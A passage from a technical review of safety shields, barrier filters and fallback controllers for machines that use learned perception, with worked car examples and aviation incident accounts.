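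*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this automatically. In the main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. The grid of positions and speeds had 1.43 million cells, and the tool took 218 seconds to compute the shield. Merging neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions reduced the grid to 2,972 regions, small enough for a modest onboard computer. When the ball was described by its energy instead of its height, the grid needed only 1,300 cells and the shield took 5 seconds to compute.

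The tool simulates each action from only a few points in each cell, so it can miss a dangerous outcome that starts between those points. The guarantee is therefore statistical. None of 10,000 simulated runs was unsafe, which gives 99% confidence that fewer than about 0.053% of runs would be unsafe. At 120 seconds each, the runs covered about 333 hours, which is useful evidence for a bouncing ball but far short of the billion hours relevant to an airliner.

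Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the rules directly in terms of real numbers instead of using a grid. Their robot drives through an unknown area using laser distance measurements. One rule forbids turning right if an obstacle is too close for the turn, and another limits each forward move to less than the measured free distance. If the proposed command breaks a rule, the shield searches for the nearest command that obeys them all.

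Several rules together may leave no permitted command. Before deployment, the researchers therefore check that the rules are realizable, meaning that every possible combination of measurements and past moves leaves at least one permitted command. Testing is a poor substitute for this check. With one group of settings, the shield never ran out of commands in 500 trial episodes, but the researchers' check found situations where it would.

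The researchers tested the shield on several neural networks, including one that they had deliberately deprived of its laser data.

| Network and shield | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, no shield | 87% | 3% |
| Fully trained, collision rules | 87% | 0% |
| No laser data, no shield | 22% | 78% |
| No laser data, collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| No laser data, collision and anti-loop rules | 47% | 1% |
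| No laser data, both sets of rules and nearest safe command | 69% | 1% |

The collision rules prevented the blind network's crashes, but in most runs the robot then moved back and forth until time ran out. Extra rules against repeating a recent move in the same place helped it escape. The remaining collisions happened even though the shield applied its rules correctly, because the laser measures only along separate beams and can miss an obstacle between two of them.

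The rules can also ignore this robot's momentum, because each command moves it a fixed distance. Checking only the next move would be too late for a car that needs 10 metres to stop, so its rules would have to include the stopping distance.

Other recent shields accept a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the engineer chooses a risk threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, and the shield removes riskier actions. A few violations still occurred in training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) gives a shield that keeps the system in its safe set with at least a chosen probability at each step. The risk accumulates over many steps, so at ten steps a second, a 99.9% guarantee per step falls to about 55% over a minute.

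A shield can also learn its model during operation, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It then has to allow some actions whose effects are still uncertain, because otherwise it would never collect the data needed to learn those effects.

### Safety filters

A safety filter changes a proposed command only as much as needed to keep the plant safe, whereas blending mixes two controllers' commands. The most common kind of safety filter uses a control barrier function h of the state, which is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere.

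For the car approaching a wall, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a = 5 m/s² is the hardest possible braking. It gives the distance that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. The filter requires that h never fall faster than h per second. With 10 metres to spare, the margin may shrink by up to 10 metres per second, and with 1 metre to spare, by only 1 metre per second. It can therefore approach zero but never cross it. After t seconds, h is still at least e^(−t) times its starting value.

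To turn this into a limit on the command, let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a). Requiring this to be at least −h gives

u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

At 10 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, h is 10 metres and the limit is 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 15 metres, and fully at 10 metres. A permitted command always exists while h is zero or positive, because full braking keeps h constant.

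For machines with several commands, such as steering and braking, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard general form. The filter chooses the command u that minimises

½‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to

L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α(h).

L_f h is the rate at which h changes when the command is zero, and L_g h is the effect of each unit of command on that rate. For the car, they are −v and −v/a. The function α sets how fast the margin may shrink, and in the car example α(h) = h. The optimization problem is a quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear conditions, and small computers can solve it many times a second. For the car, which has only one command, the solution is the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit.

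The proof assumes that the filter updates continuously. At 24 metres, it allows the car to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the car held that command for a full second, it would be 13 metres from the wall at 12 m/s and would need 14.4 metres to stop. A filter that acts at intervals therefore needs an extra margin.

A predictive safety filter works with intervals from the start. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, describe it as solving a feasibility or optimisation problem at each step so that the plant stays within its limits. The filter accepts a command only if it can find a safe plan for what comes after it, which for the car means braking to a stop before the wall. If there is no such plan, the filter looks for the nearest command that has one. The car carries out only the chosen command, and the filter then makes a new plan. If it cannot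 find one in time, the car can still follow the rest of the previous plan.

The following table compares the commands that reach the car at different distances. In each case, the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the distance is known exactly, and the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Switching and the predictive filter allow for a half-second decision period.

| Distance to wall | Switching | Predictive filter | Barrier filter |
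|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 20 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² | 0 |
| 17 m | −5 m/s² | +1.7 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 14 m | −5 m/s² | −0.9 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 12 m | −5 m/s² | −2.8 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

Switching does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes as hard as possible. The barrier filter brakes earlier and more gently. The engineer can delay this braking by letting h fall by up to 2h per second, and the car could then still accelerate at 2 m/s² from 17 metres. The predictive filter interferes least here, but it has to find a plan every half second, which is easy for a car and a wall but much harder for a machine with many moving parts or obstacles.

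### A correct filter with a wrong estimate

All three methods need an accurate distance to the wall. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall and approaching it at 10 m/s, but the new estimator gives the barrier filter a distance of 26 metres. The filter calculates a margin of 16 metres instead of 10 and allows acceleration of up to 3 m/s², which is more than the engine's maximum of 2 m/s². It therefore passes any command, although at the true distance it should allow no acceleration.

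One such command would do little harm, because the car still has 10 metres to spare. But suppose the estimate stays 6 metres too high and the advanced controller always accelerates as much as the filter allows. After about one second, the car can no longer stop in time. It hits the wall about a second later at 6.4 m/s (23 km/h), even though the filter has solved its equation correctly at every moment.

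Dean and colleagues address this by tightening the condition to allow for a known bound ε on the estimation error. If only the distance is uncertain, the car's limit becomes

u ≤ a((h − ε)/v − 1),

where h comes from the estimate. With ε = 6 metres and an estimate of 26, the limit is 0, as it should be. Their general condition also subtracts a term that grows with the size of the command, because an error in the state can make the command's effect uncertain too.

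The tightened filter can make the car brake unnecessarily. If the estimate is 20 metres and exactly right, the car brakes at 3 m/s² when it could have held its speed. If the estimate is 14 metres, the formula requires braking at 6 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The car then brakes fully, even though it may be 20 metres away with 10 metres to spare.

A smaller proven error bound reduces unnecessary braking. At a true distance of 20 metres, the old estimator's bound of 3 metres causes up to 3 m/s² of it, while a new estimator with a proven bound of half a metre would cause up to 0.5 m/s². The filter should use the old estimate until somebody proves such a bound for the new estimator.

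Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research usually studies average errors, whereas the filter needs a limit that holds in every state. For one class of estimators, they assume a bound of the form

Lγ + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current state, and L and σ are constants. Four times as many nearby examples would halve the second term. Engineers should therefore collect the most data in states where the filter can tolerate the least error.

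They tested the tightened filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated its position and tilt. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the tightened one, which allowed for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. The researchers also estimated some of the filter's constants by sampling, which could have missed the worst values. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later demonstrated the approach on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

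A designer can also build a filter without knowing the error bound. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a term to the condition that grows with the command's effect on h. The plant then stays in the original safe set when errors are small, and can leave it by only a limited amount when they are larger. With one choice of this term, errors that change the command by up to 3 m/s² could let the car's margin fall to −1 metre, so the designer could place the assumed wall a metre closer. But the researchers' guarantee that such a filter exists assumes that commands can be as large as necessary. With the same term, a car at 10 m/s with no margin left would have to brake at 8 m/s², but its brakes can provide only 5 m/s².

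Uncertainty can also leave no safe command. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example of a system whose position x must stay between −1 and 1. Its velocity is x + u, where u is the command, so without correction it drifts away from the centre. To stay within the limits, the system needs a command of −1 or lower at x = 1, and 1 or higher at x = −1. If the estimate is 0 but the system could be at either edge, no command is safe for both. Under the paper's barrier condition, this already happens when the error could exceed 0.58.

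The car avoids this problem as long as it only brakes, because braking is the right response to a wall at any distance. Steering around an obstacle introduces the problem, because the correct direction depends on which side the obstacle is on. To address this, the researchers add a second barrier that keeps the system in states where the direction of the command's effect is certain. The second barrier may need a third to protect it, and so on, but they identify conditions under which the sequence ends. The added barriers exclude part of the original safe set so that a safe command is always available in the rest.

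### Choosing between switching, shielding and filtering

| Method | What it must know | How much it interferes | What it guarantees if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | A baseline controller, its recoverable set, a plant model and a bound on state error | Replaces every command until control returns | The plant stays safe |
| Shield | A formal rule, a model that includes everything the plant might do, and the current state in the model's terms | Blocks or replaces single actions | The plant never breaks the rule, or does so with limited probability |
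| Barrier filter | A suitable function h, the equations of motion and the exact state | Makes the smallest change, often early | h never becomes negative |
| Tightened barrier filter | The same, with a bound on state error instead of the exact state | Makes larger and earlier changes | h never becomes negative, despite errors within the bound |
| Predictive filter | A plant model, the current state, a safe place to end each plan and enough computing time | Makes the smallest change that leaves a safe plan | The plant stays within its limits |

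Shields suit rules about sequences of discrete actions, such as a requirement that a valve stay open for three seconds, while filters suit smooth commands such as braking and steering. Switching needs the least onboard computation, and it uses a controller whose behaviour engineers know from years of operation. A filter can produce combinations of commands that neither controller would have chosen, so experience with the baseline is less useful for predicting how the plant will behave.

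Correction works best when bad commands are rare. If the new estimator has failed, the advanced controller may propose one bad command after another, and the filter may have to hold the plant at the edge of its safe set for as long as the fault lasts. The robot without laser data stopped colliding, but with the collision rules alone it reached its target in only 40% of runs. A baseline with working sensors would probably do better. Engineers can therefore use a filter for isolated bad commands, count how often it intervenes, and switch to the baseline when the interventions persist.

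## How can a fallback work when the failed estimator supplied information nothing else can?

Switching to the baseline works only if the baseline still has the information it needs. The car in the earlier examples can brake using its old distance estimate. But a delivery drone that finds obstacles with a camera and a neural network may have no other way to find them. If the network fails, even a well-tested controller can't steer around obstacles without their positions. The drone could land immediately, but it might be above a busy road.

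Sinha and colleagues designed Fallback-Safe MPC for this situation. MPC stands for model predictive control, a repeated planning method that predictive safety filters also use. Those filters usually rely on an accurate state estimate at every step, whereas Fallback-Safe MPC prepares a plan that the machine can finish after the estimator fails.

### Staying safe with fewer measurements

The engineer first chooses an error set, which contains all the estimation errors the controller must tolerate. For a taxiing aircraft, the set included errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in sideways position. Any larger error counts as a fault, and the method puts no limit on its size.

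The fallback measurement, y = g(x), is whatever the machine still measures correctly after the network fails. Here x is the full state, and y contains only part of the information in x. For example, a drone without its camera might still measure its tilt and velocity but not its position.

Finally, the engineer needs a recovery set, a set of safe states in which the machine can remain by using only the fallback measurement. Formally, R is a recovery set under a controller π if

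f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ R for every state x in R and every disturbance w,

where f gives the machine's next state and w stands for wind and similar influences. The simplest example is a drone that has landed in a field and turned off its motors. It doesn't need to know where the obstacles are, because it isn't going anywhere.

A recovery set is therefore an invariant set whose controller never uses the failed estimator. A drone in mid-air is usually outside this set, so it needs a plan for reaching it.

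### Two plans with the same first command

At every step, the planner computes two sequences of commands. The nominal plan continues the drone's task. The fallback plan takes the drone into the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the fallback measurement. It has to work for every disturbance within known limits and every starting state that the error set allows. In one simulation, wind could push the drone sideways at about 0.33 m/s if nothing corrected it. Over three seconds that adds up to about a metre, so a plan without correction would have to aim at least a metre inside the landing area.

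The nominal and fallback plans must begin with the same command. If the camera fails after the drone carries out this command, the drone is in one of the states that the fallback plan allowed for after its first step, so it can carry out the rest of that plan. If the nominal plan had begun differently, the drone might be in some other state, and the remaining fallback commands might not lead to safety. The drone also could not make a new plan at that point, because it would need the position that the camera no longer supplies.

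The same idea works for the car. Suppose it has no old distance estimator, and the new one is wrong by at most 2 metres when it works properly. The fallback measurement comes from the speedometer, and the recovery set contains every state in which the car has stopped short of the wall.

The car is travelling at 10 m/s and the estimated distance to the wall is 18 metres, so the true distance is at least 16 metres. The car holds its speed for half a second, which leaves at least 11 metres. Then the estimator fails and gives a distance of 60 metres. The car ignores this figure and brakes until the speedometer reads zero. Braking takes 10 metres, so the car stops at least 1 metre from the wall.

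As long as the estimator works, the planner can always find a fallback plan at the next step by reusing the rest of the previous plan and adding a step of the recovery controller at the end. A better plan may exist, but this one is enough to keep the drone safe.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem says that the machine obeys its safety limits at all times, both before and after the alarm, if three conditions hold:

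- The planner finds a valid pair of plans at the start.
- There is no alarm at the start.
- The estimator's errors stay within the error set at every step before the alarm.

After the alarm, the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. The theorem also assumes a correct model of the machine, known limits on disturbances and an exact fallback measurement.

The alarm has to go off at the first faulty step. If it goes off half a second late in the car example, the car has already acted on the estimate of 60 metres. Even if the car only held its speed during that half second, it may have 6 metres left when it needs 10.

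The method also assumes that once the true or estimated state enters the recovery set, it stays there. This assumption failed in two of the researchers' examples, a landed drone and a stopped aircraft, because a tolerable error can put the estimate just outside the set while the machine is inside it. The researchers therefore also triggered the fallback whenever the planner could find no plan.

No real alarm catches every fault, so the second theorem allows for misses. The researchers set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, and the probability that the machine obeys its limits throughout a run is then at least

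1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV.

The three subtracted terms add up to the earlier bound on missed faults. Here δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of faulty calibration runs, and TV is the change in conditions since calibration. If δ is 4%, n is 99 and conditions have not changed, the guarantee is 95%.

The guarantee can cover a whole run because the machine stops using the estimator after the first alarm, so only the first fault in each run matters.

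The machine can break its limits only if a fault occurs and the alarm misses it, so the 5% risk applies only to runs with a fault. If one run in ten has a fault and conditions have not changed, the risk is at most 0.5% per run, which is still far too high for an airliner.

The planning problem also has to be solvable in time. For machines with linear equations of motion, the problem becomes a quadratic program, as it does for a barrier filter. For other machines, the researchers check each plan against a random sample of disturbances and errors. The sample may not include the worst combination, so the theorems hold only approximately for these machines.

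### Simulated drones and a taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks.

| Task | What the machine still knows after the failure | Recovery set | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Tilt and velocity | States high enough for the drone to fly away | Climb |
| Drone crossing a road | Tilt and velocity | Landed on either side of the road | Land |
| Aircraft taxiing | Speed | Stopped | Brake |

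In the landing task, the camera normally gave the drone's position to within about 5 centimetres in each direction. After the failure it gave random positions. The drone abandoned the landing and flew into open space. With a controller designed on the assumption that the camera would always work, the drone crashed into the ground.

In the road-crossing task, the drone could not stay inside its permitted area without knowing its position, so it had to land if the camera failed. At first the planner kept a landing on the near side within reach, which made the drone slow down as it approached the road. The drone crossed only when the planner had found a way to reach the far side. With a second controller, which flew normally and looked for a landing only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road.

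Both drone tasks used a perfect alarm and show only a few flights, so they demonstrate the planning method but don't measure its reliability. They do show that a fallback has to influence the flight before anything goes wrong. *RAYA* (2026) applies a similar principle, using a learned model to predict how much safety margin the robot would keep during a recovery. The controller uses this prediction to tighten its limits while choosing its next action, instead of waiting to hand over to a separate recovery controller. But the predicted margin is a learned estimate too, so an error in it could remove the protection.

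The aircraft task also tested the alarm. A neural network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line from images produced by X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. The researchers had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. In each of 20 demonstration runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway.

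The alarm uses a second network, which the researchers trained to reproduce the same clear-weather images. This network reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between an image and its copy suggests that the first network may be unreliable on that image too. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 supervised runs in varied weather, then did 900 test runs in the same mixture of conditions.

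At every risk setting, the number of faults the alarm missed stayed within the theorem's bound. False alarms were close to zero even when the permitted risk was only 5%. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never exceeded its limits, and over 80% of the runs the fallback interrupted would otherwise have failed.

This is strong evidence that a modest number of calibration runs can make an imperfect alarm useful. But the result depends on the test weather matching the calibration weather. It also depends on a stopped aircraft being safe, which may not be true on a real runway, where another aircraft may be about to land.

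Fallback-Safe MPC also never returns to normal operation after an alarm. If the rain stops, the aircraft stays where it is.

### When the right fallback depends on the scene

A machine sometimes needs a fallback even when every estimate is accurate. For example, a drone may have the exact position of its landing pad while burning debris covers the pad. Comparing position estimates would not reveal the debris, and the best response depends on what else is nearby.

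*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) presents AESOP, a system in which a language model chooses between several prepared fallbacks. The difficulty is that the model takes time to choose. In the paper's timing tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds to reason about a scene, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 3.

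AESOP therefore splits the work into two stages. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from ordinary flights. The detector can run nearly 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. If the scene is unlike any from those flights, the language model classifies it as harmless or selects a fallback.

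Meanwhile, the planner has to keep every available landing site reachable. It plans a path to each one and makes all the paths identical for the longest time the language model could take to pick a site. This usually makes the drone slow down while it waits.

A theorem guarantees that the drone stays within its limits and reaches the chosen site within a fixed time, provided that the model answers before its deadline. It does not guarantee that the choice is right. It also assumes that the drone's state is known exactly and that no wind disturbs it, whereas the theorems for Fallback-Safe MPC allow for both state-estimation errors and disturbances.

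In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site that the language model chose. Fallback-Safe MPC, which doesn't account for the model's delay, succeeded in 23%, and a planner that looked for a path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. But the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer, less than either language model needed on average in the timing tests. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone would fly 47 metres while waiting 19 seconds for GPT-4. The comparison is good evidence for planning around the delay, but it doesn't show that those models were fast enough.

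The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge written descriptions of unusual scenes. It recommended a fallback for 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Later models are much more capable, but a good average on test scenes still does not bound the error on the next scene.

AESOP worked on a real quadrotor in a handful of staged situations. The quadrotor was supposed to land on a red box. When another drone was already there, the quadrotor landed on a blue box instead, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding area. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, AESOP can therefore resume the task after a harmless anomaly.

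The fast detector needs a representative record of ordinary scenes. In a driving simulator, a version that compared camera images directly raised false alarms in 5% of ordinary scenes. When the researchers removed every route with hazards from its record, the rate rose to 57%, because the detector flagged the unfamiliar scenery as unusual.

AESOP also needs engineers to specify the landing sites. FORTRESS, the system Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, removes this requirement by doing the slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, marks possible landing points such as flat roofs. Another model lists general dangers, such as high temperatures or people nearby. Each query takes about 4 to 16 seconds, but the drone doesn't need the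 answer immediately.

FORTRESS then turns each danger into a rule that flags any place whose description is unusually similar to that danger. For one robot, "person" and "ladder" were each acceptable, but "person on a ladder" was not. After an alarm, the drone can check a place against the rules in about 0.01 seconds and find a path in about 1.3 seconds.

On data from a real walking robot, the rules had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe scenes) of 90% with the best of three embedding models, and 73% and 66% with the other two. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of model, which engineers would have to make before deployment. FORTRESS also starts searching for a path only after the alarm, and doesn't adjust the flight beforehand to make sure one exists. Its rules treat hazards as stationary, which excludes fallbacks such as merging into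 moving traffic.

On a ship, the final fallback may be a person in a control room ashore. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that an operator can need more than 20 seconds to take control of an inland vessel, even in a simplified situation, and minutes to take control of a merchant ship. Until the operator takes over, a vision-language model in the paper's system picks one short path from a numbered set that other software has checked, or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can override the model at any time.

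The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Its choices matched human judgements better than those of simple geometric rules, and kept the vessel further from fires. Models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the slower models' scene understanding. In a single trial on the water, the system worked from the first alert to the human takeover. Because the model can choose only from checked paths, a poor answer shouldn't run the vessel aground. But the software finds open water in the same camera image that the model uses, so one camera fault could affect both the path check and the model's choice.

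Speed matters for the warning as well as for the choice. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) reports that the model that best classifies the current situation doesn't always give the earliest or most useful warning. Engineers choosing a model for a fallback system should therefore measure how much time its warnings leave to respond.

A system can also try several fallbacks in a fixed order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no safe action left first tries to brake to a stop. If that fails, it backs up to the last state in which it had a safe action, then searches more widely for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over.

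Stopping is a sensible first choice only for machines that are stable when stopped. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride, and that cutting power may release a load. A robot in mid-stride is therefore outside its recovery set even if its speed is zero. The survey also recommends ranking only responses that don't rely on the failed component.

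### Replacing part of the missing information

A machine may not need everything the failed network supplied. Perception Simplex uses a simple laser-based detector to check for obstacles that a car's neural network has missed. Bansal and colleagues first worked out the minimum information this detector must provide. To avoid a collision, the car needs the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and a line on the road that it must not cross. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle as a lorry or a pedestrian, or detect what is behind it.

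The detector compares neighbouring laser points, starting from the ground. The line between two neighbouring points is level on a flat road and at 90 degrees on a vertical surface. The detector marks an obstacle wherever this slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If two neighbouring beams hit a vertical obstacle, the slope must rise from 0 to 90 degrees over two comparisons, so at least one of the changes is 45 degrees or more. This proves that the detector cannot miss the obstacle, and no comparable proof exists for the neural network.

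The beams spread out with distance, so a low obstacle is certain to trigger the detector only when it is close. The researchers convert this distance into a speed limit:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the car's braking, L is the longest computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, their simulated car had about 21.1 metres. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, this gives the limit of 17.71 m/s mentioned earlier. The slowest measured times for the detector and the software that handles faults actually add up to about 0.048 seconds, but using this figure lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

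Weather has a much greater effect. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the laser's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated laser's range would fall from 100 metres to 10, and the speed limit would fall to about 12 m/s (44 km/h). In dense fog, the range would fall to 1 metre. The lowest beam first reaches the ground at 3.9 metres, so the detector would have no ground points to compare and could guarantee nothing at any speed. The car therefore needs a reliable measure of visibility, which the researchers leave to other work.

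The guarantee covers only obstacles that the neural network has missed. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the network doesn't detect it, the safety layer brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. The researchers accept this because the advanced controller may be avoiding a worse collision with another vehicle, and the simple detector can't determine whether it is.

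*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to air taxis that land vertically. When the network misses an obstacle in the landing path, the aircraft stops its descent and hovers. The control software also continually reports how hard the aircraft can currently brake, so the speed limit no longer has to be based on the worst case throughout the flight.

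The aircraft can descend considerably faster if it confirms how hard it can brake. With laser beams one degree apart, the detector is certain to find a half-metre-wide obstacle from about 14 metres away. If the computing delay is 0.1 seconds, an aircraft that has to assume it can brake at only 2 m/s² may descend at 7.4 m/s. If it confirms that it can currently brake at 4 m/s², it may descend at 10.3 m/s.

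Hovering is a weaker fallback than standing on the ground because it drains the battery. The aircraft can wait for an obstacle to move, but it must keep enough energy to land somewhere else.

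## What has happened when deployed systems fell back?

Most of the fallbacks described so far happened in simulators or laboratories. Fighter jets, airliners and driverless taxis have also fallen back in ordinary service, and investigators or operators have published accounts of these events.

### An unconscious pilot over Arizona

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers,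 adds on its *Auto GCAS* web page that the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

In Auto GCAS, the pilot takes the place of the advanced controller, and the baseline is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls to wings level and then pulls up at five times gravity. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, adds a safety buffer, and compares the path with a stored terrain map. It takes over if the buffered path meets the terrain, rather than when two height estimates differ, and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The fallback therefore depends on accurate navigation data, an accurate map and enough airspeed to complete the manoeuvre.

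The system had saved four pilots by August 2016, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Lockheed Martin gives the highest published count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, but Lockheed Martin's describes events of 2019 and 2020 as still to come, so the total today may be higher.

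Many F-16s still fly without the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared from radar over the sea after its pilot reported a software anomaly and showed signs of disorientation. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that, according to Taiwan's defence minister, 139 of the air force's F-16Vs lacked Auto GCAS and would get it by 2027. We can't conclude that the system would have saved the pilot, since a fault in the aircraft's software might have disabled it too. The US Navy is due to start installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

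### How the designers limited unwanted activations

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The harm from a false activation could therefore go well beyond one unnecessary climb, because the aircraft would have no protection afterwards.

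The designers defined a nuisance using a measure called time available, which is the time left until the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up before that point, so a system that acts with less time remaining isn't interrupting anything the pilot meant to do.

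The car approaching a wall at 10 m/s shows how this limit conflicts with the need for a safety margin. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so under the same criterion an intervention more than 25 metres from the wall would be a nuisance. A decision module that acts every half second and can't read the next command must be sure the wall is at least 17.35 metres away, so it reverts when the old estimate falls below 20.35 metres. That estimate may be 3 metres too low, so the wall could be 23.35 metres away. This leaves 1.3 seconds to spare, which just meets the criterion. If the module acted only once a second, it might revert 31.4 metres from the wall, with 2.1 seconds to spare. A faster computer or a more accurate estimator can therefore reduce nuisance activations without loss of safety.

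Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Without the last rule, a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre, switch the system off, or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Each of these options reduces protection, which is reasonable because the pilot is usually awake and competent, but it would be harder to justify if the system were guarding a neural network with no human on board.

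### Air France 447: a fallback to the crew

On 1 June 2009, the airspeed measurements on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris became inconsistent. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air-accident investigation agency, the BEA, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby instrument fell a few moments later.

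The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law. In alternate law, the computers no longer stop the pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift. The fallback depended on the crew recognising the problem, using the right procedure, and flying by hand at high altitude, in cloud, with less protection than usual.

The two copilots noticed it. Eleven seconds after the speed readings became wrong, one of them remarked that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. But BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the failure, when the aircraft was already in the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds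 after the speed readings first became inconsistent. All 216 passengers and 12 crew members died (AeroSafety World, 2012).

The aircraft correctly stopped relying on airspeed readings that no longer agreed. Disconnecting the autopilot was also defensible, since an autopilot acting on a false speed of 60 knots could have been dangerous. A majority vote offers little protection when the same ice can block several probes. The recovery was the weak point because it depended on two surprised pilots choosing and carrying out the right procedure within seconds. They still had the information they needed in the cockpit, since pilots can keep an airliner level without an airspeed reading by setting a known nose angle and engine thrust, much as the drones in the previous section recovered using only their remaining measurements. BEA's 41 recommendations covered pilot training, flight simulators and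 cockpit design, among other things.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: no fallback at all

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had shown −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, followed the left altimeter even though the right one was working correctly. It responded as if the aircraft were in the last moments of landing and reduced thrust.

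Lacagnina (2010), summarising the board's final report, writes that the pilots did not respond to the falling airspeed until a stall warning shook the controls. They then applied full thrust, but the aircraft was too low to recover. Five passengers and four crew members died, and 120 people were injured. The board blamed a convergence of circumstances, including air traffic control, so the altimeter was only one of several causes.

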